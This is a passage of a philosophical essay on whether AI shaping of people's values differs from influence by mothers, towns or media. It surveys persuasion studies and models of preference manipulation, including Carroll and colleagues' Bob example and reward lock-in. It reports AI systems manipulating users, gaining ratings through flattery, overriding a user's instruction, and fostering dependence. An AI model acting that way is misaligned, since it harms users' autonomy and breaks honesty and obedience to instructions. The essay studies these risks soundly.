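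They also concede that older advertising used many of the same strategies. The town is an even more awkward comparison, because its norms may be harder to notice than anything an advertiser does. Their definition excludes the town, since nobody there intends to influence Nora covertly. But if the definition requires intention, Graff's doubts about algorithms apply to the assistant as well, and if we drop that requirement to include the assistant, the town's influence counts too.

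*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't answer the complaint that manipulation undermined a particular decision. A swindler's victim may be as able to run her life as before, and still have handed over her savings without understanding what she was agreeing to.

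The assistant's influence on Nora may be more deeply hidden than her mother's. Nora can ask her mother why she mentioned the convent at dinner, and her mother knows the answer even if she lies. The assistant's makers may not know why it raised the subject when it did. Facebook tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. In the company's own example, a woman sees an advertisement for bath bombs because she has looked at pages about haircare. As Graff notes, such explanations leave out the timing, which is what Nora would most need to know.

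### Knowing where she is weak

On Graff's own account, an influence is wrong, unless something outweighs this, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares the influencer to a housing company that is to blame when its neglected building collapses on its tenants, whatever the company intended.

For Graff, autonomy requires being able to act for good reasons and choosing among those reasons in a way that fits one's own commitments and plans. The woman on Sharely had decided to spend her evenings learning French. She may have had a reason to buy the concert tickets, since going to a concert with a friend is a good thing to do. But the photos made her insecure, the insecurity made popular activities seem more important to her than usual, and she acted for a reason that wasn't really her own. One evening hardly matters, but if this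 happens week after week, she may give up French and eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages.

People also try to change each other's moods. In an example from Noggle, someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves. Graff thinks this is sometimes acceptable, or at least excusable, but more of a problem if the speaker knows that the listener has decided, after long thought, to give his limited money to conservation. A considerate person uses such methods selectively, whereas an algorithm uses them whenever they raise its score. An algorithm can also detect moods from signs that a friend would miss, such as cursor movements. According to a leaked document that an Australian newspaper reported in 2017, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied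 using this to target advertisements.

The assistant tailors its influence to Nora, while the channel and the town treat her much like everyone else. Her mother can tailor her influence too, because she has had thirty years to learn which silences make Nora feel guilty, and although a good mother mostly doesn't use this knowledge, some mothers do.

Graff also discusses an objection from Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, close to the sceptical argument, that accidental features of our surroundings lead us away from rational decisions all the time. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so an influence can reduce it even if it was never perfect. He adds that exposing someone to asbestos is wrong whether or not she develops cancer. This comparison works only if algorithms add to the risks of ordinary life. Graff thinks they do, because they target individual weaknesses in a way that daily encounters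 don't, but he describes his examples as mostly illustrative and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

Graff's conditions would also condemn a good deal of parenting. A mother who frightens her daughter with hell can predict the risk to the girl's autonomy and could refrain. Graff could accept this, or he could say that most parents create a smaller risk or do enough good to outweigh it. Either way, his principle isn't specific to AI.

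The requirement that choices fit one's commitments also works better for the concert tickets than for the convent. The tickets distracted a woman from a plan she already had, whereas Nora has a new plan that would replace most of her others, and any conversion fits badly with the life that came before it. Graff allows people to revise their plans in response to new experiences or insights, so we need to know whether the assistant gave Nora an insight or only reached her in a passing mood. A sensible way to find out is to see whether the convent still appeals to her on a busy weekday morning.

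### One source, many people

Some political philosophers think that critics of automated influence focus too much on its effect on each user. Suppose ten million people use Nora's assistant, and it has a 0.5% chance of drawing each of them towards a religious life. About 50,000 people will then want something they didn't want before. These philosophers call this stochastic manipulation, meaning influence that will probably fail with any given person but reliably shifts a group.

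In their view, an assistant with only a small chance of changing each of millions of people doesn't wrong any of them very gravely. Someone who sets out to change one woman and is almost sure to succeed shows her more disrespect than someone who tries to change millions with little chance of succeeding with each. If an unlikely attempt that succeeds were just as serious a wrong, one that fails would have to be nearly as serious, because a failed attempt isn't much better than a successful one. Then almost ten million people whom the assistant never changed would have nearly the same complaint as a woman whose life someone deliberately redirected, which is absurd.

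They argue that the serious harm is structural. A few people at one company gain the power to influence a whole population, and nobody else can measure how much they have done so. Individual consent or refusal can't settle this, so citizens have to decide together how much of this power anyone should have. The argument is persuasive about the company's attitude but less useful to Nora. As these philosophers accept, if the assistant did manipulate her, the effect on her autonomy is the same however unlikely the manipulation was.

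An AI assistant can give each user a different message, and then nobody outside the company sees the pattern across users. Television channels and national churches also influence people on a large scale, but a channel shows everyone the same programme, so viewers can discuss it and critics can respond to it.

Mothers, by contrast, are numerous and disagree with each other. If one wants her daughter to enter a convent and another wants hers to go to medical school, the daughters may each start to question what they learned at home when they meet. There would be less disagreement if the same few systems advised everyone. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) says that what generative AI writes for people tends towards an average that rarely reflects the asker's particular position. So the systems could tell users different things and still make them more alike.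 A loss of variety would matter morally because conflicting influences help people judge each one, though it would harm everyone rather than wrong Nora in particular.

### Whom does it serve, and can she leave?

The company profits when Nora keeps talking, but other influences are self-interested too. Her mother may enjoy the prestige of having a nun in the family, and the channel needs donations. Susser and colleagues report that when Uber drivers try to log off, the app may remind them how close they are to an earnings goal. A foreman could do the same in person. This difference also depends on who owns the system and how they make money. If a charity ran the assistant and ignored how long people used it, the complaint would mostly disappear.

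A more serious difference is that an assistant is supposed to work for its user. Nobody expects that of a television channel. A company that uses Nora's assistant to serve itself is more like a solicitor who secretly takes a commission from the other party, and we judge such a solicitor more harshly than a salesman who openly wants our money. This distinguishes the assistant from the channel and the town, and from a mother who has no such conflict of interest.

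People can leave AI more easily than they can leave family, culture or media. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. Guidelines on AI often fail to distinguish the two. For example, measures that protect people from fraudulent advertising do not give the passenger of a driverless car control over the car.

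Drawing on Christman, Prunkl proposes testing authenticity by checking whether users endorse their decisions on reflection. Nora may endorse her vocation whichever of the four influences produced it, so this test may not distinguish them. Agency distinguishes them more clearly. A small child can't leave her mother, and Nora might lose her job and most of her friends if she left the town, but she can close the assistant tonight.

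That would change if the assistant also answered her messages, planned her week and chose her news. She could still stop using it in principle, but she would hear competing voices mainly through it. Prunkl adds that people who hand over many of their decisions may become less able to make them.

An AI system can also provide a competing influence that someone needs. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community. She is inclined to have an abortion but fears that her family and most of her friends would reject her for even thinking about it. A chatbot could give her medical information, help her with her finances and let her consider what she wants, which would widen the options that her local culture narrows. A chatbot could do the same for Nora if her friends were all atheists who laughed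 at religion.

Kempt and colleagues also suggest how to distinguish support from interference. They imagine someone deciding whether to buy health insurance for ten years. She thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill, and gives each outcome a number for how much she would like it:

| | Ill (20%) | Well (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
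| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

She should go without insurance if these numbers are right. But people tend to undervalue the future and misjudge small risks. An adviser supports her autonomy by helping her fill in the table more accurately, for instance by explaining the risk clearly. On this view, nudging or manipulation works by removing options or changing the payoffs.

This distinction is more useful for the probabilities than for the values, because a probability of 20% can be wrong. If Nora drew up such a table for her future, the number that changed would be how much she would like life in a convent. An adviser who raised that number might have helped her discover what she already wanted, or might have given her a new desire. If she had no settled preference before, it may be impossible to say which.

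### Something to lose

If Nora's mother presses her too hard about God, Nora may stop calling, and when they argue, the mother may be the one who changes her mind. Schiller and colleagues think that people become who they are through relationships like this. They think a person forms her desires with parents, friends and coworkers, partly by seeing herself as those people see her.

They argue that generative AI can enter this process at three points: the things a person produces, the situations she acts in, and her relation to herself. At each point, it may predict what she would do or want and act on that prediction before she has acted or formed the desire herself. They call this interception. An assistant might reply to a friend before Nora has decided what to say. A companion chatbot might arouse a desire in her that none of her relationships would have led to.

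Public relations firms have tried to create desires for decades, but AI is more personal and doesn't need human staff to study the audience and write the material. An AI assistant also differs from a human secretary, who has her own life and sees her employer from outside. The assistant exists only in relation to its user and responds from within the user's perspective. Users of companion chatbots often say they like never being judged. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that shame can be crippling, but argue that being seen by another person is also part of how a self develops. They present this as a framework for further research, not as evidence that chatbots have already changed anyone's identity.

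Kempt and colleagues are more optimistic but reach a similar limit. They argue that a machine has no interests of its own, can't sensibly be blamed, and gives advice by extrapolating from the preferences of its user and others, without judging the user's character. They conclude that people can benefit from talking to machines but "should not automate our relations". In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) similarly deny that an AI system can literally respect or disrespect anyone. But they say there are still norms for how such systems ought to be, which give duties to the people who design and use them. Nora can therefore hold someone answerable for the assistant she has been confiding in, but not the assistant itself.

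An AI's makers can also change it without asking the user. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes how the company behind the companion app Replika unilaterally altered its chatbots' personalities, and cites a Harvard Business School study that found the change harmed users' mental health. People sometimes change abruptly too, but when a friend does, the user can usually ask what happened.

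The lack of mutual vulnerability matters when something talks like a friend, but it can't be wrong in itself. A novel can change a reader's life without being vulnerable to her, and nobody thinks that this wrongs her. Nora can treat her mother's warmth as some evidence that her mother cares what becomes of her. The assistant's warmth may sound the same, but it isn't evidence that the assistant cares. A television presenter is warm to everyone, and most viewers know how little that means. Of the proposed differences, this one comes closest to separating the assistant from the mother, the town and the channel, though it would do less damage if Nora kept it in mind.

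### But what about cults?

The sceptic can answer that the cult that taught Elsa to love jazz also exploited her weaknesses, and that a cult leader's warmth is often false as well. Propaganda has reached millions of people, and advertisers have long made money from people's insecurity. The sceptic concludes that if human influence already has every objectionable feature of AI influence, it makes no difference that the influence comes from an AI system.

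This is a strange defence, because most people condemn cults and propaganda, so resembling a cult in most respects is a reason to object to something. But the reply does show that what matters isn't whether the influence comes from an AI. An assistant could tell Nora why it had mentioned convents and suggest that she talk to a woman who had left one, and its makers could stop rewarding it for holding her attention. It would then have few of the features in the first table, while a mother who behaved like Elsa's cult would have most of them. A ban on all shaping by AI would cover this assistant as well as one with most of those features, but it wouldn't cover the mother.

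The defender's best remaining argument is that an assistant could combine a mother's intimate knowledge with a channel's reach, but without a mother's love. Nora's mother knows her intimately, but she has few children and presumably loves them. The channel reaches millions, but the people who run it know almost nothing about Nora. We tolerate each influence partly because of these limits. A cult comes closer to the assistant's combination, but it needs people to recruit and watch over its members, which is one reason most cults stay small.

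Differences of degree can matter a great deal, even if the sceptic is right that this is only one of them. Neighbours who gossip and a secret police that keeps a file on every citizen both collect information about people's private lives, but the gossip doesn't make the files acceptable. So the premise that there is no relevant difference looks false for an assistant with this combination of features. Nora's assistant is invented, though, and real ones may be much worse at finding people's weaknesses or at using them to change what people want.

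## How far do AI systems change what people value?

Suppose Nora has been talking to her assistant about prayer for a month. She may now believe that convents accept women over thirty, or that the state should fund religious schools. She may have booked a weekend at a convent. Or she may now care more about serving God than about her career. Only the last is a change in what she values, and it can happen independently of the others. For example, if she booked the weekend because the assistant found her a cheap one, her values may not have changed.

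Researchers have run large experiments on how AI systems affect people's opinions about policy and several on how they affect behaviour, but only a few smaller ones on anything close to values.

### Opinions about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model. The message changed opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, making the conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

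The researchers also gave some models information about the participant, such as her age, her party and her reasons for her initial opinion. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, which is some evidence against the argument about Nora's assistant, since that argument relied on the assistant's intimate knowledge of her. But knowing someone's party is very different from knowing when she is lonely, and a political opinion is different from a vocation. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence helped much more, making them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive.

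The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and stronger result. Participants discussed British policies by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

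| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in every group except the random laypeople. The coached debaters had also practised against the AI that had beaten them and seen what it would have written in their place.

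The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. Accuracy mattered much less, because participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

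These systems therefore differ from ordinary persuaders in volume rather than in any special insight into the person. The comparison also involved strangers communicating by text, so it doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than Nora's mother is in person.

The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions a second time. In this group, the effect of one conversation with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable. The effect of one conversation with a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

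Even the part of the effect that lasted needn't be a change in values. A man who learns that a policy would cost less than he thought may start to support it because of what he already cared about. Since the AI persuaded people by supplying claims, much of the effect may be of this kind, which is closer to what Russell calls updating a preference than to changing one. If the claims were false, the AI still wronged the man by misleading him about the facts, even though his values stayed the same.

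### When the assistant helps with the writing

People can also pick up opinions from an AI system that isn't arguing with them. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

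Williams-Ceci and colleagues later studied biased writing assistants on other social issues. According to the summary in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), most participants didn't notice the influence, warnings didn't reduce it, and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Since the words were the same, suggestions seem to have more effect when they arrive while someone is still composing her own view.

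Martin's point that a writer often finds out what she thinks by writing may explain this. If the assistant supplies the next sentence, she may take it for her own conclusion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that people who write with AI take mental shortcuts and so lose some of what they would normally learn by writing. An opinionated human co-author might have the same effect, which these comparisons with static text can't rule out.

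Assistants can change how people write as well as what they argue. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. The experiment did not measure what participants cared about, and an Indian woman who accepts a bland sentence about a festival may love the festival as much as before. But if she and her friends mostly use such an assistant to write about it, their readers will learn less about why it matters to them.

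### What people do

In another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI got people to give more that day without making them noticeably more generous. The German mentoring programme had a more lasting effect, but its mentors spent a year with each child, while the conversations in this experiment took ten minutes.

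People also act on personal advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. People can follow advice without changing their values, and doing so often serves those values. For example, someone who wants to be a better father and takes a suggestion about bedtime stories has found a way to do what he wanted.

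*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows that an AI assistant can change what people do without changing what they want. In the experiment, 360 participants used an assistant that inferred what they would want from earlier exchanges. When it wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it as instructed, 75% of participants sent the letter, though eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

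### Judgements of right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated the immorality of eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed four of the situations with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and the other four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

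When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 participants returned. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the situations in the control condition barely changed.

Besides the small sample, another reason for caution is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again, so the drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The control condition could hide this drift because it averaged high and low ratings together. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger study should use a chatbot that also argues away from the middle.

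They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still like it.

The word "values" in the title is too broad as well. The participants changed their verdicts on situations they had just discussed. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, which would be odd if their underlying values had shifted. A participant may decide that the manager's favouritism is more forgivable than they had thought but still care just as much about fairness.

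### Values themselves

Rahman and colleagues measured values with a questionnaire from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as goals that apply across many situations and that people rank against each other. In the experiment, 200 American adults advised strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city or stay where one's partner is happier. After writing each piece of advice, they rated from 1 to 6 how closely they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions.

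For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first spent up to ten minutes talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think, without promoting any values or recommending an answer. The other 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The main outcome was a difference between two averages:

personal focus = (average of 7 ratings for independence, pleasure and personal success) − (average of 10 ratings for security, tradition and concern for others)

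Someone who averages 4.2 for personal success and 4.6 for concern for others has a personal focus score of −0.4, which is roughly where all the groups started. Compared with the control group, who only read, personal focus rose by 0.43 points among people who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects are moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from higher ratings for personal success, while concern for others fell very little. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

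The effect had gone by the next task, so it is hard to call it a change in anyone's values. It seems more natural to say that the conversation made personal success more salient for a few minutes, much as walking past a bakery makes people think about bread. But even a brief effect can matter if someone is deciding whether to move at the time. The effect also arose without anyone asking the models to push in any direction, so a company could influence its users this way without planning to.

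The models of three competing companies changed people's answers in much the same direction. Yet neither the advice that participants wrote nor their rankings of values became detectably more alike. This is some evidence against the fear that people who consult the same few systems will end up the same, at least after one conversation.

The comparison with fixed text shows that talking with an AI had an effect beyond reading its words. But nobody in the experiment talked with a person, so it can't show that the effect is specific to AI. A friend who asked five good questions about the dilemma might have changed the answers just as much. The conversations also gave people about four more minutes to think, which may have contributed to the effect.

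### Wanting more of the machine

The best evidence that AI can create a new want concerns people's desire for AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They did this by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with warmth, humour and claims of personal experience, then adding or subtracting different amounts of it. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people talked with the model once and answered questions a month later.

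At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the conversations increased over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. It averaged 6 points higher with them over the four weeks. These versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

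This resembles Galbraith's dependence effect, but Hayek's comparison with novels doesn't fit it well. A reader who comes to love novels usually enjoys them more over time, whereas these users became more attached to something they found less engaging. That is a reason to be suspicious of the new want, even without comparing the users with selves that nobody has influenced.

The effects were modest, however, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. The study compared the model with colder AI rather than with people, so a human pen pal might have produced as much attachment.

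Akbulut and colleagues found signs that talking to AI can also change whom people want to talk to. They asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot knew nothing about the user, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire. Participants became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and especially of telling them intimate things. Users of the first two versions also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire version didn't reduce people's comfort with asking friends and experts, perhaps because it seemed more obviously mechanical.

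Every group in that study used a chatbot, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice. If the decline in comfort is real, it could matter more than any single opinion a chatbot passes on, because people who stop consulting their friends lose the criticism that Barclay says adults still need.

### What happens outside experiments

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They count a conversation as potentially distorting value judgements if the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude called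 the partner toxic and told the users to leave, without asking what they valued in a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements was less common, but appeared in more than one conversation in ten thousand. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. Users rated such conversations more favourably than average, which we would expect if people like being soothed, as Alice did.

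The researchers also looked for signs, such as regret, that the potential distortion had actually occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had written, then complained that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048%. They found no distorted value judgements, but they warn that this doesn't show there were none.

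The warning is important because regret is a poor test for this kind of change. Someone who sends a message she dislikes can compare it with what she wanted to say, but someone whose values have changed may be as pleased as Beth was. A test based on regret is therefore most likely to miss the deepest changes.

Letting someone else make a judgement doesn't always distort a person's values. People have long asked priests, mothers and advice columnists whether they were in the wrong, and there is no comparable count of how often those advisers answered too confidently.

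People who use AI for companionship may be more exposed to influence on their values. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. In 63% of the conversations, they found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important matters, and in 10.5% they found visible harm to the user or their relationships. Because the participants were volunteers and the study had no comparison group, the figures are weak evidence of how common such problems are among all users or what caused them.

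### What is still missing

None of these studies compares how much an AI and a person change someone's values, which is what the sceptic's premise is about. The experiments with human persuaders measured policy opinions and donations, and the experiment with a questionnaire about values had no human persuaders.

The studies also don't show what happens over years. The longest follow-up was ten months, but it came after brief conversations, and the longest period of regular use was four weeks. The long-term result depends on whether small effects add up. If every conversation left Nora two points more favourable to convent life, and the next one built on that, a year of Sunday conversations could change her a great deal. But if each effect mostly faded before the next conversation, or if her friends' opinions pulled her back in between, she might end the year roughly where she started. Studies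 of a single conversation can't show which is more likely.

The experiments also studied adults, whose values had mostly formed before they used a chatbot. Surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that 16% of American teenagers use chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Younger children may use them too, and a four-year-old who asks an assistant why people pray has few settled values for it to change. If Noggle is right that early influences help to create a self rather than alter one, results from adults may be a poor guide to how AI affects children.

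It may become harder to measure how far AI systems change what people value. A trial needs a control group that AI hasn't influenced, and a child who doesn't use an assistant may still have classmates, teachers and parents who do. If AI reached everybody equally, its influence would be as hard to detect as the effect of the imaginary Swedish lessons in generosity. Comparing children born before and after chatbots became common wouldn't solve the problem, because much else changed over the same years.

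## How could AI influence be limited without a neutral baseline?

Limiting AI influence requires a baseline to measure it against. That baseline is the course a person's preferences would have taken without a given influence, whatever had shaped them before. It doesn't require an unshaped self, which nobody has. Similarly, a doctor can work out how much a drug raised a patient's blood pressure by estimating what the pressure would have been without it, even though salt, stress and genes had already affected it.

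It is harder to decide which baseline to use and how to respond when a system departs from it. Some departures are welcome, just as a good tutor is expected to change his pupils.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues build on a standard tool of AI research, the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives every step a score. Designers look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function stays the same.

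Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move a person from one to another. A cognitive state includes anything inside a person that affects how she scores things, such as her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief, or a full stomach after breakfast, as a change in someone's reward function. But methods that learn what people want from their behaviour can't reliably distinguish such changes from changes in preference, so they leave the question open in their model.

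One proposal defines influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. A system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under it has this effect, even as a side effect. An objective that rewards only random actions would create such an incentive if those actions happened to change people. This definition avoids the dispute about whether algorithms can have intentions.

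The main example is Bob, who initially doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores the conspiracy content at −100 and inaction at 10, while the altered Bob scores them at +100 and −100, respectively.

Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it resembles the way some recommender systems add up clicks over time.

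| Steps | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

From three steps onwards, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, influence scores 100 × (H − 2) and inaction scores 10 × H, so the gap keeps growing. The original Bob can object only once, because the altered Bob does the scoring after the first step. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for simple cases in which the person can't change back. If the altered self's average score can exceed anything the original self could give in the long run, influence will score higher than inaction over a long enough period.

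Bob can't reliably protect himself from content he strongly objects to by giving it a much lower score. If the original Bob may lower his score to −1,000, the altered Bob may raise his own in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that both selves reject. In another of their examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered self scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. But because the altered self scores each option 20 points higher, two steps of influence followed by one of inaction score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while three steps of inaction score only 15.

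Designers could make the system look only one step ahead, so that it gains nothing from turning Bob into a believer. But some influence works immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, attract clicks right away but reduce trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods. With a longer period, though, the system may learn that it earns more reward by making people addicted.

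### How a system can lock someone in

Scoring everything by the preferences a person starts with works if Bob starts with his original outlook. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, three steps of conspiracy content score 300 and three steps of inaction score −300, so the system will keep him a believer. Even if he returns to his original outlook and wants to be left alone, the system will use the old scores and try to convert him again.

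This is the problem of reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

They also describe a kitchen game in which a person and a robot make soup. The person comes to like whichever job she has been doing, and at first she cares only about carrying plates. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more chances to do a job she likes if she preferred carrying onions. A robot that maximises her real-time reward may therefore block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. A robot that maximises her initial preferences may stop her from ever picking up an onion, in case she comes to like it. In both cases, the robot interferes with her actions to control her future preferences.

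Serving someone's initial preferences can also push him away from the person he was. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If left alone, he never tries to become one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will hate life as a poet once he has it.

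Lock-in could affect whole populations. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, everyone has a personal assistant that estimates its user's values and pulls her towards that estimate, which lags behind changes in her values. Suppose a bereavement moves a woman from 0 to 1 on a scale of values while her assistant's estimate is still 0. If the assistant pulls her back by half the gap and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the gap, she moves to 0.5 and the estimate rises only to 0.1. People in the model also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a woman's values and her assistant's estimate can both stay out of date. The strength of the assistant's pull is assumed rather than measured. The model also assumes that each environment has a best set of values, so we can't use it to determine which changes are improvements.

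### Whose scores should count?

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whose scores count. The table shows what each objective recommends for Bob and Derek. Bob's results apply when he starts with his original outlook and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
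| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become with an inactive system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not change her course | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
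| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward permits the most influence, because the original Bob's opinion never counts. It also resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information that would have lowered the rating.

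Privileged reward would work if designers knew which of a person's selves to trust, but that is the hard question. Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are all attempts to answer it by comparison with an inactive system.

**Natural shifts.** Under this objective, the system scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if it had done nothing. People can therefore grow, and the system gains nothing by changing them. In the original example Bob would never have become a believer by himself. But suppose his friends are drifting that way, and he has a 40% chance of joining them by next year. The scores for that time are then:

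- conspiracy content: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20
- inaction: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

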